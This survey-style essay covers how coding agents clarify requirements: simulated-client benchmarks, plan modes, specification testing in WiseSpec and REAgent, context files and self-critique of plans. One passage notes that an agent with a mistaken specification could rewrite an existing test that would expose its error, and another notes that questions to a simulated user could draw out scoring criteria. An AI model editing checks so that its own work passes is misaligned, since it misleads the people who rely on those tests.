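Writing a document helped on all three sets, even though the user supplied nothing new. For games, it accounted for 0.261 of the total gain of 0.406. The user's answers mattered more for the other two sets, adding 0.400 of the 0.492 gain for apps and 0.275 of the 0.388 gain for websites. The game score for the bare request is so low that the agent may have missed something basic that the scoring required, which would exaggerate the document's benefit.

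Asking questions probably helped more here than it would with a real user. The simulated user answered from requirement documents based partly on the benchmarks' scoring rubrics and tests, so a well-aimed question could draw out a scoring criterion almost word for word. The document that the model wrote alone did not have this advantage, so its gain is easier to trust, although the baseline did not get an equal budget for extra work.

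### Clarification on paid freelance jobs

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from 100 software projects on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from the original conversations between client and freelancer, and two reviewers with industry experience checked the resulting tasks.

The coding agent receives an incomplete request and a workspace. It has unlimited time to inspect the files and question a simulated client who knows the complete requirements. A supervising model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it. Once the agent decides it has enough information, it builds the software without further contact with the client. A task counts as a success only if the software passes every acceptance test. The researchers test the agent's understanding of the requirements by questioning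 it in a separate run from the same starting point, so that their questions don't give hints to the agent that writes the code.

Nine models completed between 39% and 67% of the tasks, with GPT-6 Astra the highest. To measure how much the client's answers contributed, Li and colleagues ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions:

| Model | No contact with the client | Questions before coding | Complete requirements from the start |
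|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Giving Luna complete requirements raised its success rate by 69 percentage points, and asking questions raised it by 43, or 62.3% as much. For Flash, the gains were 66 and 34 points, so asking achieved 51.5% as much. With only 100 tasks, the margins are wide (33 to 53 points for Luna's gain from asking), but the effect is clearly large. Even with every requirement, Luna failed a quarter of the tasks and Flash failed more than a quarter, so better questions alone would not have made them reliable.

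The agents fell short mostly because they stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the requirements that were missing at the start, depending on the model. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem. When the client fully explained a requirement, the agents later described it wrongly 2.8% to 6.4% of the time and incompletely 2.4% to 14.9% of the time.

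Li and colleagues also let Luna and Flash keep asking questions while they coded. Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%, even though both agents could still have asked everything at the beginning. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with current requirements as answers and code changes piled up. The agents may also have started coding early because they could always ask later, and then never asked. Their scores on the requirement questions fell as well, which fits both explanations. Stronger models might handle this freedom better, but the researchers did not test them this way.

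### Simulated users and real ones

The simulated users in both benchmarks answer from a complete list of requirements. Real users often have not thought about a question until somebody asks it, and may change their answer after seeing a first version. The mind changer in ReqClarifyBench also changes its answers, but it still works from a finished document. In the Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, some perhaps because the client had seen work in progress.

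Simulated users also make mistakes. In SWE-Clar, the supervising model sent back 561 of 4,418 draft replies, and about 300 of those drafts were wrong. Corrections fixed most of them. Without a supervisor, at least 7% of the simulated client's replies would have misled the agent. Real clients have nobody to check their replies, so a real freelancer probably gets some wrong answers too.

To check their simulated users, Chen, Zhong and colleagues had two people read 180 conversations and identify which of three characters the simulated user was playing in each. The readers were right 95.8% of the time. This shows that the three characters behave differently, but the readers did not compare them with real developers facing the same questions.

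*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from real people. Its tool, TiCoder, generates possible tests for a piece of code and asks the user to judge them or supply the correct output. Answering a question such as "should this input give this result?" fills a gap in the specification and makes it more precise. Participants could generally judge the tests, but the tasks were simple, and the researchers warn that stating the right output is often harder in practice.

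### How plan modes work

An agent can show the user a complete plan for approval instead of asking separate questions. Most coding agents have a *plan mode* for this, in which the agent may read the project but not edit it until the user accepts a plan.

In Claude Code, the user turns on plan mode with a keyboard shortcut or by typing /plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, *permission modes*, the agent then reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. The user can edit the plan, send it back with comments or approve it. Edits to the project are blocked until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. On approval, the user chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent continue with an automatic safety check on its actions. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) had found a looser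 restriction in December 2025, when the agent still had tools for writing files and little more than repeated reminders in the prompt kept it from using them.

New interactive sessions normally begin in "auto mode" rather than plan mode. Auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Yet Anthropic's training lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* teaches engineers to begin in plan mode, let the agent interview them, and correct the plan before the agent writes any code.

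Other companies' tools work in much the same way. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a read-only mode in which Google's coding agent asks about the user's goals before proposing a strategy. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a default mode, in which the agent starts work immediately, and a plan mode, in which it explores, asks questions and waits for approval. For jobs that take hours, OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) recommends a detailed design document that the user can check before the agent begins and the agent updates as it works.

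Specification tools such as spec-kit add a second point of approval. *Beyond Vibe Coding*, by the software company Fluendo, describes a process in which a person approves the specification before the agent writes a plan, so they can correct the goal before reading any steps.

### The case for approving a plan

In *How I Use Claude Code*, the developer Boris Tane (2026) says he never lets the agent write code until he has approved a written plan, and calls this the most important thing he does. He argues that it prevents wasted effort and keeps him in control. Anthropic's lesson gives a similar reason, which is that without a written plan, a reviewer doesn't see the change until the code is finished and corrections are slow.

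A person approving a plan can also catch a mistake that the agent's own tests would miss. If an agent proposes to fix the OpenRefine bug by "chang[ing] the whitespace settings in the TSV and CSV branches", a maintainer can spot the problem in seconds. An automatic critic can also review the plan, but it can't check it against what the maintainer wants unless somebody has written that down.

Plan approval works only if the plan states the decision. A plan to "correct whitespace handling in the importer" describes the same mistake, and the user would probably approve it. Leth complains that in finished-looking plans, he can't tell a considered choice from an arbitrary default. He found himself making small fixes to the written plan and leaving the underlying approach alone, so he now asks for options and their drawbacks before the agent writes a plan.

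Takeuchi (竹内, 2026), a Japanese developer, reports the same trouble in *Claude CodeのPlan modeをやめてみる* ("Trying life without Claude Code's plan mode"). The plans were long and plausible, so he approved them without much thought. The agent then carried them out in full, including the parts that rebuilt functions the project already had. He switched to a short prompt that makes the agent question him about the design one step at a time, and kept a record of each decision.

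*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) gives some reason to distrust the appeal of a well-organised plan. In its experiment, 50 people reviewed solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems, some containing a deliberate error, in six formats. People preferred the formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but found errors more reliably in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also marked correct solutions as wrong more often in the formats they preferred. The experiment used explanations of short problems, though, and a maintainer who knows a project well may be better at judging a plan to change it.

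There is little direct evidence on whether approval helps. Neither ReqClarifyBench nor SWE-Clar includes a step in which a person accepts or rejects a plan, so their results support asking questions and writing requirements down but do not show that approval adds any benefit. Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs*, have registered a study in which developers will refine a set of tests before a model writes the code. The study was still at the design stage when Rosa presented it in March 2026, and no results appear to have been published since. All participants will use the same process, so the study can describe how people handle it but cannot compare it with direct execution.

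### The case against plan modes

Ayman Nadeem built a desktop coding app, Nuanced, around the idea that planning would become the most important part of programming with AI. The app discussed a request with the user, pointed out ambiguities, wrote a lasting specification and, after approval, implemented it. *Plan mode is dead* (Nadeem, 2026) explains why this failed and why plan modes in general have become less useful.

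In Nadeem's account, plans once gave agents precise instructions and helped people understand what they were building. Better models need fewer instructions because they can explore a project and make reasonable assumptions. People still need to understand the software, but Nuanced's users had little interest in long generated specifications. Nadeem's team added a guided tour of the important parts, but this only added more text to the screen. Nadeem concludes that the thinking people do while planning is valuable, but doesn't necessarily make the resulting document valuable.

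The evidence on instructions is mixed. In SWE-Clar, Luna met 37.5% of the requirements without any contact with the client, so even a cheap model can infer a good deal. But it completed only 6% of the tasks, because one wrong guess is enough to fail a task. Stronger models would presumably guess better, though no model can infer a preference if the request and files contain no evidence of it. Nadeem's argument is therefore stronger against long plans than against questions.

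Nadeem also objects to finishing the plan before starting to build. People learn from a first version and change their minds, and Nuanced forced them to "finish thinking" too early. Agents in SWE-Clar did much better when they asked everything first, which seems to conflict with this objection, but the simulated client's requirements never changed, so the client could not learn anything from seeing a first version. Asking early makes sense for what users already know, but an early prototype may work better if they will only recognise the right answer when they see it.

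Tim Kellogg raises a different worry in *Plan Mode Is A Trap* (2026). He asked 10 to 15 job candidates to each build a small web app with any AI tools they liked. The more time candidates spent planning, the longer and more complex their implementations became. He does not know why. Planning may have added unnecessary features, or candidates who found the task difficult may have planned more and then struggled anyway.

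Whether planning is worthwhile also depends on the size of the task. Vaughan (2026), in *Planning Mode in Practice*, recommends Codex's plan mode for large restructurings and unfamiliar code, but considers it a waste of time for fixing a typo or adding a missing check, where gathering context and answering questions can take ten times as long as the change. Tasks in between can use a quicker form of approval. In Baumann's revision, Codex explores the project, shows the user a short summary of its intended direction, and drafts the full plan only after the user agrees. The user can then reject a wrong approach after reading a few lines instead of pages of detail.

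## Removing unneeded requirements and making the rest testable

Expanding a specification can introduce errors. The agent may add a requirement nobody wants, such as making OpenRefine's two definitions of whitespace agree. It may also add requirements that contradict each other. For example, making the two definitions agree contradicts the requirement to leave CSV import unchanged.

The agent may also write down a guess as a fact. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A bug report mentioned files ending in ".Z" without giving Python's name for their compression format. The agent assumed the name was "Z" and wrote a faulty patch. The name is "compress", which the agent could have found by running one line of Python.

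### Tracing each requirement to evidence

To prune a specification, an agent can ask what in the request or the environment supports each requirement. Zhou and colleagues applied a similar rule to the reference answers in SWE-RPG. They kept an implicit requirement only if evidence in the repository supported it and it agreed with the finished fix. An agent at work has no finished fix to consult, but it does have the request, the code, the tests and the documentation. For the OpenRefine bug, the check might look like this:

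| Candidate | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| TSV cells keep their spaces with trimming off | The request | Keep |
| TSV cells lose their spaces with trimming on | The option's label and an existing test | Keep |
| CSV import stays the same | The request names only TSV, and one class handles both formats | Keep |
| Trimming removes every Unicode whitespace character | A mailing-list thread says that it currently does not | Remove, and mention it to the user |
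| Univocity strips spaces unless told not to | The library's settings, or a trial import | Record as a fact after checking |
| Nobody depends on the faulty TSV behaviour | None | Label as an assumption |

The evidence has to support the requirement itself, not just the fact behind it. The thread about Unicode shows only that the two definitions differ, which isn't enough to justify a requirement based on that difference.

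An agent should not remove every requirement that lacks written evidence. Breaux and Singhal (2026) point out in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* that people often have needs they never write down. Such needs rarely appear in a model's training data, so the model is likely to guess them badly. If a requirement is plausible but unsupported, the agent can turn it into a question or label it as an assumption.

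Some software teams already do this. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied specifications written for coding agents in 114 open-source projects and interviewed 15 practitioners for *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*. Some projects marked unresolved points "NEEDS CLARIFICATION". One practitioner explained that an agent facing an open decision may "just assume something". Most of those interviewed also favoured listing what a task excludes, which should help stop an agent from reintroducing a requirement it has already removed.

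### Selecting subgoals from a tree

An alternative to deleting surplus goals is to keep them all and use only a few at a time. Ruihan Yang, Jiangjie Chen and colleagues took this approach in *SelfGoal* (2024), which they tested in games such as auctions and bargaining. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. A language model divides the main goal into subgoals, which form the first branches of a tree.
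2. On each turn, the model reads the current situation and selects the few subgoals at the ends of the branches that seem most useful.
3. The agent chooses its next action with those subgoals in its prompt.
4. The model divides the selected subgoals into more specific ones in light of what happened, and the algorithm discards any that nearly duplicate an existing subgoal.

SelfGoal improved the agents' results in these games, but its selection method suits advice better than requirements. A bidder can ignore a subgoal about the last round of an auction until that round arrives. But a requirement to leave CSV import unchanged must hold at the end, even if it seems irrelevant while an agent edits the TSV branch. SelfGoal also builds most of its tree while the agent is acting, so only the first step happens beforehand.

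Later researchers have applied similar ideas to requirements. Breaux and Singhal describe methods that arrange possible interview questions in a hierarchy and prune it to decide what to ask a user. Recent coding systems mostly keep the whole specification in a document and test it.

### Turning a requirement into a test

Claudino and colleagues list four things that make a specification verifiable: a statement of what counts as success, a way to check it, the cases the check must cover, and a condition for being finished. One project in their sample requires its tests to run at least 80% of the server code and supplies a command that fails below that figure. Another requires query results within five seconds for networks of up to 500 devices. One practitioner's team also writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent might treat "should" as optional.

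The OpenRefine specification says that CSV import must yield the same cells as before the change, under either setting. This is clear to a person, but a program can't check it without a record of the old behaviour. An agent can make that record before it edits anything, by importing a small CSV file with the old version, once with trimming off and once with it on. Since the import option treats tabs as whitespace but not non-breaking spaces, the old version should give these results:

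| Cell in the CSV file | Trimming off | Trimming on |
|---|---|---|
| "data1" with an ordinary space on each side | Unchanged | Both spaces removed |
| "data2" with a tab at the end | Unchanged | Tab removed |
| "data3" with a non-breaking space on each side | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The agent saves the cells that the old version produces, even if they differ from this prediction. After the fix, the test imports the same file under both settings and fails if any character differs. The row with non-breaking spaces would expose a patch that merged the two definitions.

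The test covers only three cells, but the requirement covers every CSV file. The test may also preserve unintended behaviour, so the row with non-breaking spaces should be marked in a comment as only recording current behaviour, which a later developer may change.

### How WiseSpec tests a specification

Tian (2026), in *WiseSpec*, automates much of this work for coding tasks. WiseSpec builds on two earlier systems. Specine, from 2025, works on single functions. It looks for differences between a requirement and the code that a model has generated from it, then revises the description of the requirement to correct the model's understanding. REAgent deals with whole software projects. It follows the same main steps as WiseSpec, and Kuang and colleagues describe them in more detail:

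1. *Gather context.* The agent starts with the request and the code it concerns, then follows the program's dependencies to other relevant code.
2. *Fill in a template.* REAgent's template has nine headings: background, problem, steps to reproduce it, actual behaviour, expected behaviour, environment, root cause, solution and additional notes. Under "solution", the agent states what to change, where to change it and which correct functions must stay as they are. The document is therefore partly a specification and partly a plan.
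3. *Write code and tests.* The agent writes a trial patch from the document. It also writes tests for the reported problem and for existing behaviour that should survive. REAgent produces ten test scripts for each task.
4. *Score the requirements.* The score is the number of scripts that the patch passes divided by the total. If the patch passes them all, the system accepts it as the final answer. Otherwise it treats the requirements as possibly deficient.
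5. *Classify the fault.* A model labels the problem as a *conflict* (the requirements contradict the request), an *omission* (they leave out something important) or an *ambiguity* (different agents could read them differently).
6. *Revise and repeat.* The agent rewrites the requirements, code and tests. The system keeps the version with the best score and records advice that failed to improve it. REAgent normally stops after four rounds.

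Suppose the first draft for OpenRefine says only that TSV import must keep spaces at the edges of cells. A trial patch based on this draft makes TSV import ignore the trimming option. A test that imports a TSV row with trimming on fails because the spaces are still there. The model labels the fault as an omission and adds the condition that spaces are kept only when trimming is off.

Tian says the three types of fault cover every possible fault, but none of them fits a requirement that is merely unnecessary. If an extra requirement doesn't contradict the request and the code satisfies it, nothing in the process removes it. WiseSpec therefore adds and tightens requirements more than it removes them.

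### Results on 100-task samples

Tian compared WiseSpec with Claude Code on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports and feature requests on GitHub. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified use Python projects, while SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks in several languages. Tian ran both systems with the same models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from each version. The table also shows how many patches *applied*, meaning that version-control software could insert them into the code without an error.

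| Model | Benchmark | Claude Code: applied | Claude Code: resolved | WiseSpec: applied | WiseSpec: resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Lite | 72% | 36% | 100% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Verified | 77% | 46% | 93% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Pro | 84% | 24% | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen-Plus | Lite | 89% | 26% | 100% | 28% |
| Qwen-Plus | Verified | 80% | 33% | 98% | 37% |
| Qwen-Plus | Pro | 77% | 20% | 99% | 26% |

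WiseSpec resolved more tasks in every comparison, and its largest gain was on SWE-bench Pro with DeepSeek. When Tian repeated the SWE-bench Pro comparison with the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code resolved 53% of the tasks and WiseSpec resolved 56%, a difference of three tasks that could easily be due to chance.

Some of WiseSpec's advantage may have little to do with requirements. A patch that doesn't apply fails however well the agent understood the task, and many more of Claude Code's patches didn't apply. On SWE-bench Lite with DeepSeek, half of the Claude Code patches that applied were correct (36 of 72), compared with 39% of WiseSpec's. Claude Code had the better rate among applied patches in four of the six comparisons. This makes the gain hard to interpret, but it doesn't prove that the requirements were useless, because the patches that didn't apply may have belonged to harder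 tasks.

### Whether the specification caused the gain

WiseSpec differs from Claude Code in how it searches the project, writes tests, retries and chooses among attempts, as well as in having a written specification. Tian did not remove these parts one at a time, and gives no costs. Kuang and colleagues did replace parts of REAgent, and measured the average fall in its resolve rate across two models and three benchmarks:

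| Replacement in REAgent | Fall in resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Keyword search instead of exploring the code step by step | 9.5 points |
| A model's verdict on the requirements instead of running tests | 7.7 points |
| Free-form requirements instead of the template | 3.3 points |
| Ordinary test feedback instead of classifying the fault | 2.3 points |

Finding the right code and running tests mattered most. The template mattered less, which is consistent with the small differences between formats in the SpecFirst experiments. Every variant wrote requirements, so even these results don't show how much having requirements helps.

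Retrying accounts for much of REAgent's success. With DeepSeek, REAgent resolved an average of 25.7% of tasks after one round and 34.7% after four. Trae-agent, a coding agent without a requirements stage, resolved 24.7%. At similar cost to one round of REAgent, ten rounds of Agentless, a system that follows a fixed sequence of steps, resolved only slightly fewer tasks (24.0%).

Without a separate requirements stage, Claude Code also did about as well as REAgent. With DeepSeek, it resolved 36%, 46% and 24% of the tasks on the three benchmarks, compared with REAgent's 37%, 46% and 21%. These figures come from separate papers, but both report the same scores for Agentless and Trae-agent, so the tasks were probably the same.

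### When code and tests share a misreading

A wrong specification can still get a perfect score because the agent's own tests match its misreading. For example, if the requirements include unifying OpenRefine's definitions of whitespace, the trial patch makes CSV and TSV imports remove non-breaking spaces, and the new tests check that they do. The existing tests also pass because they cover only ordinary spaces, so the system accepts the patch.

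A project's existing tests give some protection because the people who wrote them are unlikely to share the agent's misunderstandings. However, REAgent can revise these tests, since a legitimate fix sometimes changes old behaviour. An agent with the wrong specification could therefore rewrite the test that would have caught its mistake.

Many of the generated tests are also wrong. Kuang and colleagues checked them against the developers' fixes and found that only 15.0% to 27.4% were correct after one round, depending on the model and benchmark. After four rounds, the range was 30.5% to 56.1%. A faulty test may reject a good patch, or pass whether or not the bug remains. A failed test is therefore weak evidence of a bad requirement, though running the tests still worked better than asking a model for its opinion.

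REAgent derives its tests from the requirements, so the improvement in the tests over four rounds suggests that the requirements moved closer to what the developers wanted. But the agent also repaired the tests directly, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from changes to the requirements.

### Whether extra requirements do harm

In their September 2026 survey, Breaux and Singhal say that unnecessary requirements reduce agents' success and increase their token use. They cite *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), a study of *context files* such as AGENTS.md, which give coding agents standing instructions about a project. The study supports the claim about token use better than the claim about success.

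Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of coding agent and model. On 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects, the agents resolved an average of 59.6% with no context file, 57.8% with a model-written file and 62.0% with the developers' own file. On 300 tasks from popular projects, they resolved an average of 48.8% with no file and 48.3% with a model-written file. The first version of the paper concluded that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder. The revised version presents this only as a hypothesis and reports that neither kind of file had a statistically significant effect on success.

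The increase in cost is clearer. Files written by models raised the average cost by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others. The agents mostly followed the files' instructions, so they ran more tests and read more of the code. In the experiment closest to pruning, the researchers removed the section on testing from the model-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again. The cost fell by 21% on one set of tasks and 16% on the other, with no significant change in success.

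Much of the added text repeated what the agents could find elsewhere. When the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, the model-written files raised success by an average of 2.7%. So before adding an instruction, it is worth checking whether the agent would find the same information anyway.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on success in 288 runs on up to 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with one. The experiment was probably too small to detect a moderate effect. In one project, the file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code then ran the full suite less often and finished about 24% sooner. Khatri noticed this pattern after the fact and only in that project, but it shows how a specific instruction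 could save work. Khatri also cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, in which context files made agents finish faster and write fewer tokens.

These results apply only indirectly to specifications, because a context file covers every task in a project and a specification covers one. Resolve rates may also understate the harm. Tests check that the required behaviour is present, but they seldom fail a patch for adding a feature nobody requested, which somebody then has to review and maintain.

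### Specification quality and code defects

In October 2026, Claudino and colleagues looked for a link between the quality of a project's specifications and that of its code. They scored the specifications and plans in their 114 projects from 0 to 3 on ten qualities, including clarity, completeness and verifiability, for a maximum of 30. They compared projects that scored at least 23 with those that scored 18 or less. The first three measures come from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults, and cover 100 of the projects. The other two come from the projects' GitHub records.

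| Measure | Median, low scores | Median, high scores | Rank correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.235 | −0.18 |
| Likely vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.092 | −0.13 |
| Complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 137.2 | −0.21 |
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 11.8% | −0.21 |
| Number of contributors | 3 | 12.5 | +0.20 |

A rank correlation runs from −1 to +1, so all of these are weak. The evidence on defects is also mixed. For likely bugs, the correlation is statistically significant, but the difference between the high and low groups is not. For vulnerabilities, the group difference is significant, but the correlation is not. Complexity, which counts the possible paths through the code, gives the most consistent result.

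None of this shows that better specifications cause better code. The researchers did not control for project differences such as size, age or programming language. High-scoring projects had about four times as many contributors, and larger teams may both write better specifications and review their code more carefully. SonarQube's "bugs" are warnings rather than confirmed failures, and its results vary between languages. The researchers counted bug fixes by looking for words such as "fix" at the start of commit messages, so a team's writing habits could affect the count.

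Claudino and colleagues propose testing for a causal effect with benchmarks that include, weaken or omit one practice at a time, such as saying what should happen when an outside service fails. Researchers could then see whether the agent asks about the gap, fills it acceptably or breaks a constraint.

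## Self-critique of a plan by the model that wrote it

Self-critique needs no user, test suite or second model, so it is easy to add to any agent. Because it adds no new information, it can help only if the model detects something when rereading the plan that it missed while writing it.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, set out the procedure as a loop:

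1. *Draft.* The model receives the task and writes a plan.
2. *Critique.* In a separate prompt, the same model receives the task and the plan, and gives a verdict with reasons.
3. *Stop if accepted.* If the verdict is that the plan is correct, the loop ends and returns the plan.
4. *Try again.* Otherwise the program adds the plan and the critique to the drafting prompt, and the model writes another plan.

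The program also stops after a set number of rounds, ten in most of the experiments. It then returns the latest plan, even if the critic has just rejected it.

The critic can accept a wrong plan, which the agent then carries out. It can also reject a correct plan, and the model then has to replace it with one that may be worse.

### What decides whether the loop helps

Suppose each draft is an independent attempt that is right with probability p. The critic accepts right drafts at rate t and wrong drafts at rate f, and the loop runs until the critic accepts one.

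In any round, the critic accepts a right draft with probability pt and a wrong draft with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise it rejects the draft and the situation is the same as before. The rejected rounds therefore cancel out, and the accuracy of the accepted plan is:

Accuracy = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Here is the result for a model that is right half the time, with a critic that accepts 95% of right drafts:

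| Wrong drafts accepted (f) | Accuracy after the loop | Average number of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 66% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.9 |

The self-critique loop multiplies the odds that a plan is right by t/f, where t is the share of right drafts the critic accepts and f is the share of wrong drafts it accepts. The loop therefore helps only if t is greater than f. A critic that accepts nearly everything is of little use, even if it rarely rejects a good plan.

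*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to predict how much a critic will improve a model's answers. The paper tests the formula on all 144 pairings of 12 models, redrawing each answer up to ten times. The predictions matched the measured gains better with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the formula assumes unlimited attempts.

### When the draft and the critique share a mistake

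The formula treats drafts as independent attempts with the same chance of success. That assumption fails if the model has misunderstood the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model misunderstands 40% of tasks and gets every draft of those wrong, but gets five out of six drafts right on the rest. Half of its drafts are still right overall. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.1, the formula gives 90%, but the loop reaches only 59%, because redrafting never produces a right plan for a task the model has misunderstood.

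The critic may share the misunderstanding. If it also reads the OpenRefine report as covering every kind of import, it will approve the first draft that changes the CSV branch.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. Hiding the wrong answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, since it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. These figures won't carry over to checking a plan, which is quite different from reading a scan, but they show that a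 model's second attempt can be far from independent of its first.

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers, and they accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more like their own. These results support using a separate critic, ideally a different model.

Plausibility may explain part of the effect. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model reviewing wrong answers from other sources changed 99% of the irrelevant ones but only 75% of the most plausible ones. A model presumably finds its own errors plausible. The bias is not universal, though. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching its own errors, but GPT-5 also had more trouble with Gemini's errors than with its own.

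### The early evidence against self-critique

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write and check plans for 100 problems in Blocksworld, where a robot hand moves blocks one at a time to rearrange stacks. Without critique, GPT-4's plans were correct 40% of the time. Up to 15 rounds of self-critique raised this to 55%, and replacing the critic with VAL, a program that validates plans, raised it to 88%.

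GPT-4 endorsed 54 of the 55 final plans that were right and 38 of the 45 that were wrong. The second figure is worrying for anyone who relies on the verdict, but it probably overstates how often the critic accepted wrong drafts in general. The loop ends when the critic accepts a plan, so wrong drafts that it accepted are overrepresented among the final plans.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that self-critique could make answers worse. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Some earlier studies had reported gains because their programs used the answer key to decide when to stop, which prevented the model from changing correct answers. With the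 answer key used this way, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems each from Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to points so that no two connected points share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and objects. The last two columns of the table come from separate tests of GPT-4 as a critic.

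| Problem | One attempt | Self-critique | 15 attempts with a verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 79.3% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 84.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

In graph colouring, the critic was more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. At those acceptance rates, the formula gives an accuracy of 11%, so the loop would have lowered accuracy even with unlimited rounds. In Mystery Blocksworld, the critic was nearly six times as likely to accept a right plan as a wrong one, which would raise accuracy to about 19% with unlimited rounds. But it accepted so few plans that it would accept one within 15 rounds less than a tenth of the time. The program usually ran out of rounds and returned the last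 plan.

For Game of 24, the formula gives 29%, far above the actual 3%. One reason is that Stechly and colleagues measured the critic on a set of mostly easier puzzles. Another is that the drafts were not independent, since each prompt contained all the earlier failures and the critic's comments on them. Those comments were often false. In graph colouring, for example, GPT-4's criticisms cited connections that did not exist.

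In the column for 15 attempts, GPT-4 received no criticism, only the same question repeatedly until a verifier accepted an answer. This worked better than self-critique on every kind of problem, so Stechly and colleagues concluded that reliable checking mattered far more than advice. Their Blocksworld results partly contradict this, since the model solved 60% of the problems when the verifier reported only that a plan was wrong, but 87% when it also identified the first error.

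### Checking one action at a time

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reported much better results in December 2025. They gave the critic the rules of the domain, which list each action's preconditions (what must be true before the action is possible) and its effects. For every action in the plan, the critic had to:

1. find the action's preconditions in the rules,
2. check whether each precondition held at that point, and
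3. apply the action and write down the resulting state.

Only then could it conclude that the plan was correct, that it was wrong, or that it did not reach the goal.

In one example, the goal is to put block b2 on b5 and b3 on b2, leaving b1 on b4. The first draft puts b3 on b2 and later tries to pick up b2. The critic accepts the first eight actions but rejects the ninth because b3 is on top of b2. The second draft removes b3 first, but by then b5 is on top of b3, and the critic catches that as well. The third draft builds the right stack and then tries to pick up b1 from the table, although b1 is already on b4, where it should be. The critic later approves a plan that lifts b1 off b4 and puts it straight back. The approval is correct because the plan is valid, but checking preconditions and goals does not remove needless steps.

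Gemini 1.5 Pro improved on every set of problems in the main experiments. For comparison, the researchers also ran the loop with VAL as a perfect verifier:

| Problems | One draft | Self-critique | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
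| Logistics, harder version | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-grid, harder version | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

Logistics problems involve delivering packages by truck and plane, and in Mini-grid a robot uses keys to get through rooms. For the first two rows, the critic was also given eight worked examples of critiques, and the program took a majority vote of five critiques of each plan. With a single critique per plan, the Blocksworld figure was 85.5%.

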